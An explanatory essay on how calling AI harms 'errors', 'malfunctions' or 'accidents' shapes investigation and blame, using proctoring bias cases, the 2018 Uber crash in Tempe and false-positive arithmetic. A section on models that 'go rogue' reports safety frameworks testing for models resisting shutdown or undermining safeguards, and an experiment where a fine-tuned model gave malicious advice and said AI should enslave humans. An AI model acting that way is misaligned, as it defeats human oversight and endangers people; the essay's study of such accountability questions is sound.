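# How classifying AI harms as technical errors affects investigation and accountability

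## What counts as an error, and against what standard

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now help decide whom the police arrest, which students a university suspects of cheating and which buildings a military strikes. When such a decision harms someone, people usually call what happened an error, malfunction, false positive, accident or violation. The term they choose affects the investigation, because an engineer told of a malfunction looks for a broken part, while a lawyer told of a violation looks for a person who broke a rule.

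In practice, the word "error" means little until someone names the standard that the system, or the person using it, fell short of. Opinion divides most sharply over this word, yet both sides tend to assume that everyone knows what an error is. One side holds that the word excuses the people responsible, because it makes a harm look like a chance fault in a machine. The other holds that honest reporting requires a mild word, because an organisation hears about its mistakes only if its staff can admit them without fear of punishment.

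### One disparity, several descriptions

Remote proctoring software replaces the human invigilator in exams that students sit at home. It runs on the student's own computer, records through the camera and microphone, and flags movements, sounds and glances that its makers associate with cheating. Teachers then decide whether a flag is evidence of cheating. One component, face detection, checks whether a face is in front of the camera, not whose it is.

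During the Covid-19 pandemic, a task force at the University of Southern California investigated whether the university's proctoring software treated students of colour differently. Ananny (2022), a member of the task force, recounts the inquiry in *Seeing Like an Algorithmic Error*. The task force confirmed that the system had a higher error rate for dark-skinned students than for light-skinned ones. It found no evidence that any student had suffered harm or discrimination, so it had identified only a disparity and a risk. Its members could locate the fault in many places, each of which pointed to a different responsible party and a different repair.

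| Where the fault lies | Who has to answer | What would repair it |
|---|---|---|
| The face-detection data and models work worse on dark skin | The vendor | More data and a software update |
| The student sits in poor light or moves too much | The student | A lamp in front of the face, and keeping still |
| The software expects a silent, static room | The university, which had such rooms on campus but did not provide them at home | Suitable rooms, or exams that do not need them |
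| Nobody raised the disparity when the university licensed the software | The university and the vendor | Testing and disclosure before purchase |
| Teachers trust the flags and overlook their own biases | Teaching staff | Training |
| Large classes depend on cheap, standardised exams | The university's leadership | Smaller classes or an honour code |

The vendor gave the first two descriptions together. It promised an update, which it said the university could not have independently verified, and advised students of colour to light their faces from the front and keep their heads still.

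In January 2021 the provost announced that the university would stop using the product, Respondus Monitor, citing concerns about fairness and privacy. By Ananny's account, the task force's rationale had focused more narrowly on the tool's unreliability. The university kept its plagiarism detectors and large classes, which is consistent with that rationale. Unreliability is a good reason to drop one tool, but it isn't a reason to rethink the surveillance of exams, and it would no longer apply once the vendor fixed the tool.

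### Error, failure, harm, accident, incident

Ananny uses "error", "mistake", "breakdown" and "failure" interchangeably, and says so. For tracing consequences it helps to keep the neighbouring words apart.

An error is an output or act that departs from a stated standard. A harm is damage to someone's health, liberty, property, rights or prospects. Either can occur without the other. If a system wrongly flags a student and the teacher quickly dismisses the flag, the error probably hurt nobody. A system can also harm someone while working exactly as its makers designed it.

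Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, define a service failure as the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. They reserve "error" for the deviant part of the system's state, which may never affect that service, and "fault" for the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of the error. In this scheme, a training set with too few dark faces could be the fault, a mistaken internal result of "no face" the error, and the flag on the teacher's screen the failure. An accusation of cheating would be the harm. In everyday usage, the false flag is also an error. The word "adjudged" implies that somebody has to decide which cause to name.

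Calling a death an accident denies that anyone intended it but leaves open whether someone was careless. A driver who crashes while reading a text message, for example, has had an accident but may still be negligent. The word "incident" implies even less. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), a paper for the OECD, defines an AI incident as any event in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of a list of harms. Harm from use alone qualifies, so an AI incident need not involve an error.

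### Three standards

The first standard is the technical specification, the statement of what a system must do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Philosophy of Computer Science* quotes the philosopher Raymond Turner, who defines a specification as something that people have given "correctness jurisdiction over an artefact". If a program doesn't match its specification, the program is wrong and the programmers have to change it.

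But a specification can fail to capture what people wanted, so errors can also be judged against a second standard, the purpose of the deployment. In 1950, Alan Turing distinguished errors of functioning, in which a machine does not carry out its instructions, from errors of conclusion, in which it carries them out and still fails at its task. Avižienis and colleagues allow for both standards, writing that a service can fail because it breaks its specification or because the specification described the system's function inadequately.

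Ananny cites a case involving the airline TUI. In 2021, British air accident investigators found that TUI's software had been miscalculating the weight of loaded aircraft. It treated every passenger with the title "Miss" as a child weighing about 77 pounds, while an adult counted for about 152. Each adult woman who booked as "Miss" therefore lowered the estimate by about 75 pounds. The software applied its rule correctly every time, so its calculations were errors only when judged against their purpose, which was to estimate the aircraft's weight. TUI changed the software to go by age.

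The third standard is the legal or moral duty owed to the person affected. An operator can breach this duty even when the system meets the other two standards. In 2022 a federal judge ruled that Cleveland State University had violated the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, when it used proctoring software to scan a chemistry student's bedroom before a test. The objection was to the scan itself, and a sharper camera would have made it more intrusive.

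Machine learning makes it harder to separate a system's specification from its purpose, because developers seldom write down the right answer for each case and instead measure the system against past cases with recorded outcomes. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that a system's error profile, a tally of its mistakes by type, should ideally be measured against the decision that is right from a social perspective, which data scientists' usual accuracy figures may not reflect. In *Getting Beyond 'Minimizing Harms' of Algorithmic Systems*, Johnson (2023) describes how Amazon hoped its experimental recruiting tool would avoid bias against women, but trained it on ten years of employment data from a male-dominated industry. The tool marked applicants down for signs of being female. Such a tool can closely match the records it learned from and still fail at the purpose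 it was built for.

People sometimes demand an explanation when there has been no error. *Unraveling the Nuances of AI Accountability* (2024), a review of research across disciplines, sorts the events that trigger an accountability process into errors and biases, harmful consequences, and breaches of law or contract. The first and third categories correspond roughly to standards described above. Harmful consequences can trigger the process on their own, so an operator who proves that the system met its specification may still have to answer for harm or for a breach of law or contract.

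### Whether errors are found or made

If an error exists only against a standard, whoever chooses the standard has a good deal of control over how many errors there are. Ananny builds his central claim on this, arguing that algorithmic errors are "not found but made" by people who decide how much of a system to look at (the code alone, or also the contract, the classroom and the budget) and who have the power to define success. Some observers of an event will see an error where others see none.

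On this basis, Ananny begins a typology of errors that sorts them by how they are explained. One explanation is biased data. The proposed repair is a larger and more varied dataset, which leaves out the question of whether the system should exist. A sentencing algorithm trained on the records of everyone ever imprisoned would have complete data but could still perpetuate a history of discriminatory policing. Another explanation is misuse by a third party. When the American Civil Liberties Union tested Amazon's face recognition product and got false matches between members of Congress and arrest photographs, Amazon replied that the testers had misused the tool. This explanation makes customers responsible for learning the recommended settings, and nobody asks who should set the defaults. The third explanation is that errors are a necessary step towards a better product, which is how Ananny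 reads Tesla's defence of its more aggressive driving modes. The company offers no repair because it wants to learn from the mistakes, and other road users become part of the experiment without their consent. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes a similar explanation, the "inevitable" bug, for which no one seems to be to blame.

Ananny acknowledges that the typology is unfinished. It also doesn't account for explanations that are both convenient for the company and true. A company that blames its data, for example, may be right.

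A blunter objection is that some outputs are false from any perspective. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams and held him for 30 hours after a facial recognition system wrongly identified him as a robber. The proctoring case also rests on facts that don't depend on perspective. *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* (2022) examined Respondus Monitor, the product Ananny's university dropped, in the exams of 357 students at the University of Louisville. On average, the software detected a face for 92% of the exam for lighter-skinned students and 78% for darker-skinned students. Darker-skinned students received 6.07 flags per exam, compared with 1.19 for lighter-skinned students, and most of the difference came from "missing from frame" flags.

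The Louisville researchers then watched the 298 recordings still available. They found no significant difference between the groups in how many students left the frame or showed signs of cheating, though they saw possible cheating in only 12 videos, too few for a firm conclusion. Darker-skinned students were slightly more often lit from behind or from the side, which may account for part of the gap. The researchers did not match individual absences to individual flags, so they could not say which flags were false. Still, the figures are hard to explain unless many of the flags were false.

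The strongest form of the claim, Johnson's statement that "we aren't 'locating' problems, we're creating them", fails because Ananny's own story begins with a task force confirming an error rate, which is a kind of finding. A more modest claim is harder to dismiss. The facts settle whether a given face was in the frame, but not how many missed faces make a product unacceptable, or whether an inquiry should stop at the detector or go on to the purchasing office. *Oops?* (Ananny and Hudson, 2025) comes closer to this version, arguing that whether a system works or fails depends on which thresholds matter and on who has the power to diagnose, repair and assign responsibility. The *Report on the Designing Accountable Software Systems Workshop* (2026) describes participants making a similar point about measurement in general. They observed that choices about what to measure often contain policy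 judgements that are then treated as objective features of the algorithm, and that regulated organisations can end up defining for themselves what compliance means.

Power also matters because even when evidence decides a case, as the objection says it should, one side may control that evidence. Robin Pocornie, a Black student at VU Amsterdam, complained that Proctorio, another proctoring program, kept showing her the messages "face not found" or "room too dark", and that she had to sit exams with a lamp shining in her face. In late 2022 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found enough in research on face recognition and skin colour to presume discrimination, and gave the university ten weeks to rebut it. At that point, according to *anti cheating software could be racist says human rights institute* (Erasmus Magazine, 2022), an external investigation carried out for Proctorio was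 still unpublished and the university had released nothing on how long other students took to log in. The university, which held the login data, later produced an analysis of it. In October 2023, according to *University's use of online proctor in exams 'not discriminatory'* (Times Higher Education, 2023), the Institute accepted that Pocornie had not had more trouble than other students and attributed her difficulties to things such as a poor connection or her glasses. It added that the software might still discriminate in other situations.

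### What the choice of word can change

The Institute did find fault with how the university handled the complaint, which it had let lie for seven months. *‘VU didn’t discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint’*, in the campus newspaper Ad Valvas, reports that the Institute attributed the delay to racial discrimination. The university's own statement, *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023), reports the finding as being that it "did not handle the student's complaint with sufficient care". The ruling does contain language about care, but the university left out the more serious finding of discrimination.

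The university apologised and promised to review its complaints procedure, but it owed no money, because the Institute's decisions are not binding and it cannot impose fines or award damages. The university was held accountable without being held liable. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a court, a regulator, a parliament or an ombudsman. Liability is the legal form of accountability, in which the law attaches a consequence such as compensation. A harm can warrant accountability without meeting the conditions for liability.

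What people call a harm may affect this process from the start, because it may influence what investigators examine. A university that hears its detector has a high error rate will test the detector, but may never examine why it bought the software. The name may also affect who answers for the harm: the vendor, the teacher, the university, the student with the lamp, or nobody. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* divides the accountability relationship into explanation, debate and consequences, and these two effects fall within it. The name may also affect what anyone learns, which is separate from that relationship. An institution can explain itself, apologise and even pay, then license similar software the following year. It can also learn a great deal from a report that blames nobody.

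## Malfunction, and harm from a system that works as built

A malfunction is the failure of a system or part to perform to its own specification. The term covers only technical failures, not failures of purpose or duty. A webcam that goes dark during an exam has malfunctioned, but one working as built has not, even if it scans a student's bedroom in breach of the Fourth Amendment. The distinction matters in law because a malfunction can trigger a duty to report or serve as evidence of a defect. However, people also use the word loosely for any bad outcome where a machine was present.

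The case against using "malfunction" loosely rests on three premises, none of which is true by definition. The first is that calling a harm a malfunction places its cause in a component. The second is that a fault in a component calls for a repair. The third is that the inquiry ends once someone has made the repair, before investigators reach the decisions about design, deployment and management that allowed the harm. If all three hold, using the word diverts investigators from the people best placed to prevent a recurrence. But a whole system can fall short of its specification, as a part can, and the meaning of "malfunction" doesn't determine when an inquiry should end.

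### Accidents without a broken part

Engineers who work on system safety, a discipline concerned with hazards in whole systems, argue that accidents can happen without a broken component. If so, placing the cause in a component can do damage. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, sets out their view, drawing on Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of the field. Engineers can test the reliability of a single component, but no such test can establish safety, which depends on how software, operators, procedures and surroundings work together. A reliable component can still contribute to harm, as when accurate facial recognition helps a malicious user to marginalise people reliably. Safe systems can also include unreliable components. Aviation can use an unreliable weather model safely because crews update its forecasts with live measurements and pilots train for sudden changes.

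Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, describe an example from the control systems of the 1970s and 1980s. An adaptive controller keeps a machine steady by repeatedly estimating a mathematical model of it from incoming data. If the machine runs smoothly for long enough, the data vary too little to determine the model's coefficients, so the estimates drift until the controller starts to oscillate. The oscillation produces more varied data, the estimates recover and the machine becomes steady again. An engineer who investigated afterwards would probably find the controller working normally.

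In 1984 Charles Perrow used the term "normal accidents" for accidents that arise from the interaction of parts in a complex, tightly coupled system, where trouble in one place spreads quickly to others. He held that such systems will have them sooner or later. His view is awkward for anyone who wants more accountability, because "it was bound to happen" can also be used as an excuse. A rival school points to organisations that have run hazardous systems for long periods without major accidents, through redundancy, constant training and a culture of vigilance. Williams and Yampolskiy report an attempt to reconcile the two views, in which a good safety record breeds complacency and daily practice drifts away from written procedure. On that account, there is usually someone who can be asked why the drift went unchecked.

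Dobbe was responding to the first *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of research for governments, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report sorted the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and warned that malfunctions could do serious harm even when users intended none. Dobbe objected that the text left it unclear whose intentions and responsibilities counted. Lay users can't be expected to spot a flaw inside a model, but developers can foresee a type of failure once they know about it, and he argues that their job then includes preventing the resulting harm.

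The latest edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), keeps the heading "Risks from malfunctions" and puts two topics under it, reliability challenges and loss of control. It drops bias, which the 2025 edition also listed there, because it covers only risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. It lists Dobbe as an informal reviewer. A summary of the report by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes malfunction risks as failures, such as fabricated information or misleading medical advice, that can cause harm when users leave them unchecked or take them at face value. If that summary is accurate, the report's account of malfunction still focuses on the user.

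The objection to the heading is partly right. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice may not be malfunctioning in the strict sense, since developers seldom write a specification for each answer. The three categories also have no obvious place for a system that harms one person while working as specified for a well-meaning customer. But a heading in a survey doesn't determine how an incident is investigated, and the same edition has a chapter on risk management that covers institutional challenges as well as technical ones. The vocabulary is also widening elsewhere. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a separate heading for "system safety assessment" and distinguishes defining a system's purpose from checking that it works as specified.

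### Bugs that nobody expects to fix

The second premise, that a fault calls for a repair, looks safe until one considers how people talk about software. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that computers were eroding accountability, and named four barriers to it:

- **Many hands:** so many people contribute to a system that it is hard to say whose contribution caused a harm.
- **"Bugs":** developers treat faults in software as a natural hazard.
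- **The computer as scapegoat:** people blame the machine, which has no moral agency, and look less hard for anyone who does.
- **Ownership without liability:** companies own the software but use their terms of service to disclaim responsibility for it.

Nissenbaum worked from an account of blame in which a person must have helped to cause the harm and been at fault in doing so. The first barrier makes it harder to see who caused the harm, and talk of bugs makes it harder to see who was at fault, because nobody is to blame for bugs if they are inevitable. She used "bug" broadly, for errors of modelling and design as well as coding, and wrote that people accepted them as the "consequence of a glorious technology for which we hold no one accountable". Calling a harm a technical error may therefore lead to no repair at all, which is a different problem from a repair that ends the inquiry too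 soon.

*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, applies the four barriers to machine learning. It notes that the errors considered unavoidable change over time. Better debugging tools can turn a bug that was once unavoidable into a sign of negligence. Machine learning has the opposite effect, adding to the errors considered unavoidable, because some of its errors are statistical. Developers distrust a model that is right every time, since it has probably memorised its training data and will do badly on new cases. If a skin cancer detector has an expected accuracy of 94%, its developers can respond to any wrong answer by saying that they expected some errors. If accuracy then falls well below 94% in use, they can call that a bug too, and never establish whether carelessness or a change in the patients caused it.

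The excuse that errors are inevitable is harder to answer than the one Nissenbaum addressed in 1996, because it is partly true. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a legal summary, relays the finding that no combination of current methods eliminates all failures. Some errors are inevitable, but that doesn't mean a hospital had to buy the detector, or that no doctor should look again at the moles it cleared. Some errors also don't have a statistical origin. Cooper and colleagues mention models meant to identify criminals from physical characteristics. Such a model may beat chance on its test data, but it rests on a false premise that somebody chose.

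### The crash in Tempe

Whether a repair ends an inquiry depends largely on who is conducting it. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing as a self-driving car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber's software was driving, and the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. The timeline below comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

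| Seconds before impact | The software's label for Herzberg | Its prediction and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Stationary, or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it |
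| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough. But whenever the software changed its label for her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it treated her as a series of new objects with no history of movement as she walked across the road. The design also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

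Uber had built in the one-second pause, which it called action suppression, because it was concerned that false alarms would make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if braking at no more than 7 metres per second squared could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would not brake hard to reduce the impact. The operator was responsible for doing that, and the software did not alert her when the pause began.

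The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians. Uber had set it to switch off whenever the self-driving software was on, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

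The self-driving system reported no sensor or system failure on that trip, and investigators found no mechanical defect that could have affected the car. The software could disengage and sound an alert after a sensor error or system fault, but this safeguard did not help when the system was working as designed. One could still call the shifting labels a malfunction of the perception software, since a classifier with a category for pedestrians ought to use it. The NTSB treated them as a limitation that was to be expected in a system under development and that Uber should have planned for.

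The agency then looked well beyond the software and found that Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division or formal safety plan, and that Arizona required very little of companies that tested with an operator on board. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions", according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019). So the third premise fails as a general rule. The NTSB's mandate helps explain why the agency looked further. It investigates causes and recommends changes but does not assign blame, and the law keeps its reports out of damages suits. A vendor that wants its product back in service has less reason to keep investigating.

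The board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, also rejected the word "accident" in a statement attached to the agency's "Highway Accident Report". He wrote that accidents are unforeseeable, whereas this was "a crash that was predictable and avoidable". The report's title and his statement can both be right if "accident" means only that the crash was unintended.

### The operator as the faulty part

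When the machine has not malfunctioned, the obvious alternative label is "human error". That label also requires a standard for judging the person's conduct, and in this case there were several. Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone, which company rules prohibited. According to the NTSB's analysis, she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the phone. In roughly the last three minutes before the crash, she glanced down 23 times, and she looked up only about a second before impact. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data contradicted her. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

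Yet "human error" can misdirect an inquiry in the same way as "malfunction". If an inquiry treats the operator as the faulty part, the repair is to retrain or replace her. Research consistently finds that people monitor automation badly, and worse when it rarely fails. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one, which let it put more cars on the road. It had cameras facing its operators but seldom reviewed the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, its reviews identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule, as Vasquez later did. Uber dismissed nine and retrained nine.

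The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road, the lapse closest to the impact, as the "probable cause" and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, oversight and safety culture as contributing factors. The website Visual Expert objected that this wording "points the finger at Ms. Vasquez". In IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019), Sumwalt instead calls the actions of both the software and the operator "symptoms of a deeper problem", the safety culture. The agency's findings support him, since it concluded that this culture helped to create the conditions for Vasquez's distraction.

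The criminal case also centred on the operator. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023). Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to the article *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*.

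The researcher M. C. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for what can happen to people in Vasquez's position. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) summarises the idea: a human operator with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the passengers. The Tempe case fits this only in part. Vasquez had control that she didn't use, and she was breaking a rule, so the blame was not simply misplaced. But she faced criminal charges for a lapse that the design of her job had made likely, and the software's only warning came a fifth of a second before impact, too late for any driver to do much.

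### Models that "go rogue"

With recent AI models, blame can shift the other way, from people to the machine. In September 2025 Google DeepMind expanded its safety framework, which sets out the risks it will test for and the safeguards it will apply, to include scenarios in which a model resists being shut down. The Register's headline was "AI gone rogue". Companies' own language is drier but has a similar grammar. OpenAI's April 2025 framework includes a research category for a model's ability and propensity to "act to undermine safeguards placed on it", which presents the model as the one acting and mentions no person.

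Singhal, who collects these examples, argues that this language describes half of what happens. A model counts as rogue only when it crosses a line that people drew, so the same behaviour may be rogue under one policy and permitted under another. Its judgement comes from the people who produced its training data, ranked its outputs, wrote its guiding principles and set the thresholds for testing it. Singhal calls the result the mirror image of the moral crumple zone, because here people blame the machine in their explanations, if not in law. Singhal proposes that incident reports state who made the decisions as well as what the model did.

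A word for behaviour that no user asked for is still useful, because it keeps investigators from wasting time looking for a malicious user. In an experiment that Singhal cites, researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on a narrow set of insecure computer code. On unrelated prompts, the model then gave malicious advice and asserted that AI should enslave humans. But the word does not explain the behaviour, and the explanation in this case began with a dataset that people had chosen.

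Tracing responsibility to everyone who shaped a model also brings back Nissenbaum's problem of many hands, because thousands of people may have written the data and ranked the outputs. Singhal proposes holding each person responsible according to their knowledge, authority and ability to intervene. Under that test, the developers and deployers remain responsible, but most of the writers and rankers do not.

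### What a precise name makes possible

Defenders of technical labels can reply that some failures really are component faults, and that engineers need to name a fault before they can repair it. Williams and Yampolskiy note that two pressure gauges gave conflicting readings during the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which added to the confusion. Which gauge to trust was a question about a component that no study of the plant's management would have answered in time. An investigation that examined culture and incentives without first checking the components could leave a broken sensor in service.

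The Tempe crash supports this reply more than critics of technical language might expect. Uber had changed its software by December 2018, when it resumed testing on public roads. The new software kept an object's history when its label changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and braked in an emergency without the pause, even when braking could only reduce the impact. Uber had also moved its radars to a different frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 metres away and braked in time to avoid her. The company reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the pause, though it was testing at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph in Tempe.

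These repairs depended on exact descriptions such as "the software discards an object's history when it changes the label". "The car malfunctioned" would have been vaguer and, on the strict definition of malfunction, probably wrong. Equally exact descriptions of problems in the organisation led Uber to put a second operator back in the car, install cameras that sound a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds, and set up a separate safety department.

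The slower changes were less certain. Uber told the NTSB in 2019 that a full safety management system would take four to five years, but in 2020 it announced the sale of its self-driving unit. Arizona, whose oversight the NTSB had listed as a contributing factor, had not changed its testing requirements by the time the investigation closed, so other companies could still test there with one operator, as Uber had done.

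## False positives and the choice of an error rate

Uber paused its car's emergency braking to reduce false alarms, which meant the car would sometimes brake too late. Anyone who builds a system to sort cases into "yes" and "no" faces a similar tradeoff between false alarms and missed cases. Developers can count both types of mistake in tests, so they can often estimate how many people a system will wrongly flag before anyone uses it.

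### How a rare target produces many false flags

A classifier is a program that assigns cases to classes, such as "fraud" and "not fraud". When it flags a case as fraud, the result is a true positive if the case is fraud and a false positive if it isn't. When it doesn't flag a case, the result is a true negative if the case isn't fraud and a false negative, or miss, if it is.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
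|---|---|---|
| Base rate | members of the class ÷ everyone screened | How common the target is |
| Sensitivity | true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives) | Share of the class that the system finds |
| False positive rate | false positives ÷ (false positives + true negatives) | Share of everyone else that it wrongly flags |
| Precision | true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives) | Share of flags that are right |

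Suppose a government screens 1,000,000 people for a fraud that 1% of them have committed, using a system with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. The system flags 9,000 of the 10,000 guilty people and 9,900 of the 990,000 innocent people. More than half of the 18,900 people it flags are therefore innocent, which gives it a precision of about 48%. Yet it classifies 98.9% of the people screened correctly, so its vendor could truthfully advertise it as almost 99% accurate.

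The low base rate explains the result. There are 99 innocent people for every guilty one, so a small share of the innocent outnumbers a large share of the guilty. If only 0.1% of the population had committed the fraud, the same system would produce 900 correct flags and 9,990 wrong ones, a precision of about 8%. Precision measured in one population is therefore a poor guide to precision in a population with a different base rate.

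People use "error rate" for both the false positive rate, here 1%, and the share of flags that are wrong, here 52%. An official who quotes 1% and a critic who quotes 52% can therefore both be right about the same system.

Most classifiers give each case a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which a case is flagged. The middle row of the table below repeats the example, and the other rows use invented but plausible figures for a stricter and a looser threshold.

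| Threshold | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Correct flags | Misses | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 70% | 0.2% | 7,000 | 3,000 | 1,980 | 78% |
| Original | 90% | 1% | 9,000 | 1,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| Looser | 97% | 4% | 9,700 | 300 | 39,600 | 20% |

Moving from the stricter threshold to the original one catches 2,000 more guilty people and wrongly flags about four more people for each one caught. Loosening it again catches only 700 more and wrongly flags about 42 more people for each. A better classifier could reduce both kinds of mistake, but moving the threshold reduces one only by increasing the other. The best threshold depends on what happens to the people flagged. The looser threshold may be sensible if a flag leads to a second look by a doctor, but it would be hard to defend if a flag led to an arrest.

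### Whether a foreseeable error is an accident

The number of innocent people flagged, about 9,900, is fairly predictable, even though nobody can name them in advance. If the system's mistakes are independent of one another and its tested error rate holds in use, the total will fall between about 9,700 and 10,100 in 95 out of 100 such screenings. Whoever sets the threshold can know this beforehand and could choose a different threshold or decide not to use the system.

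Harms from false positives can be seen as decisions and not accidents, because the operator accepted that there would be thousands of false positives when choosing the threshold. This argument is stronger for the total than for any individual case. The operator doesn't want to flag any innocent person, so each false positive is unintended. A flag also does no harm until somebody acts on it, so part of the decision may belong to an investigator or caseworker who never saw the threshold.

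The obvious reply is that every screening method has an error rate, including those that rely on people. Even without software, eyewitnesses pick out the wrong person, caseworkers misread files, and military targeters misidentify people. A state that gave up every method with a known error rate would have to stop policing and paying benefits. Blaming an agency because it knew its error rate would also reward agencies that never measured theirs. Companies have more mixed incentives, since a vendor that disclosed its error rate may later cite the disclosure as a legal defence.

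Having an error rate isn't enough to condemn a system, but that doesn't justify any particular rate. A rate is easier to justify if the operator measured it on the people and under the conditions where the system would be used, and compared it with what would have happened without the system. The comparison has to include the number of cases decided, because a machine with half a caseworker's error rate that decides twenty times as many cases will wrong ten times as many people.

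How badly a wrong flag can hurt the person flagged also matters, as does whether somebody with enough time and independent information checks the flag before anyone acts on it. An agency can refund a wrongly imposed fine, ideally with compensation. But no later correction helps someone whom a military has killed, so only a check beforehand can protect them.

### What engineers and campaigners mean by error

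Disputes over error rates often go unresolved because campaigners see a high rate as a reason to stop, while engineers who work with machine learning see it as a reason to collect more data and carry on. Aradau and Blanke, in *Algorithmic Surveillance and the Political Life of Error*, trace this disagreement to a change in how technical people treat error. In the nineteenth century, Alphonse Bertillon identified French suspects by measuring their bodies, and Francis Galton promoted fingerprints as a better method. Both tried to keep error within bounds, and a method that exceeded those bounds could lose its credibility. Machine learning engineers use errors to adjust the model.

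Criticism can then improve the product. Aradau and Blanke recount that complaints about face recognition doing badly on darker skin led to large efforts to collect pictures of faces in Africa and Asia. TU Delft's *The political dimension of algorithmic error* (2023) draws the same lesson from an art project. Dancers moved unpredictably to fool software that analyses how people walk, but unusual movements are good training material. The British campaign group Big Brother Watch had reported that police face recognition was wrong nine times out of ten, but it also argued that the live version would be too great a risk to civil liberties even if its accuracy improved.

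Training a model and choosing its threshold are separate steps, but the language of "optimizing" error can blur them. Training reduces a model's mistakes. The threshold then divides the remaining mistakes between innocent people whom the system flags and suspects whom it misses. Data cannot settle how many innocent people it is acceptable to flag to avoid missing one suspect. Aradau and Blanke treat this trade-off as a political decision. They cite the computer scientist Anil Jain, who told a British court that he knew of no face recognition system without some errors, that the right settings depended on the intended use, and that most systems let the user change them. A police force that can change the settings can therefore be responsible for the error rate, even if the vendor proposed it.

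Jain was giving expert evidence in a case that Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, had brought against South Wales Police. The High Court ruled for the police in 2019, partly because an officer checked each match. The Court of Appeal reversed the ruling on discrimination in 2020 because the force had never tried to find out whether its software had an unacceptable racial or sexual bias. That finding did not require the judges to decide how many errors would have been acceptable.

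### Arrests after face recognition matches

When police search for an unknown suspect, the software compares a picture of that person with a database and returns the faces most like it. If the culprit isn't in the database, every face the software returns belongs to someone else. Larger databases produce more false matches. In a database of ten million photographs, a false match rate of one in a million per comparison would produce about ten.

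Detroit police arrested Robert Williams over watches stolen from a shop. According to the *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represented him, the police took a photograph that facial recognition software had matched to poor-quality footage and showed it to a witness in a photographic lineup. The ACLU calls this a rigged lineup. The software had picked the photograph because it resembled the thief, so a witness who chose it added little independent evidence.

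The city agreed to pay Williams $300,000, as White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, reports. The ACLU summary lists the rules that the police accepted:

- A match can't justify a lineup without independent evidence, and a match plus a lineup can't justify an arrest warrant.
- Detectives must document their other evidence and get two supervisors to sign off.
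- Witnesses see one photograph at a time, never the one that the software returned, and don't learn that there was a match.
- Analysts must record the quality of the picture and how many other photographs of the same person the search failed to return.
- The department must audit every case since 2017 in which it used a match to obtain an arrest warrant, and tell prosecutors where there was no other evidence.

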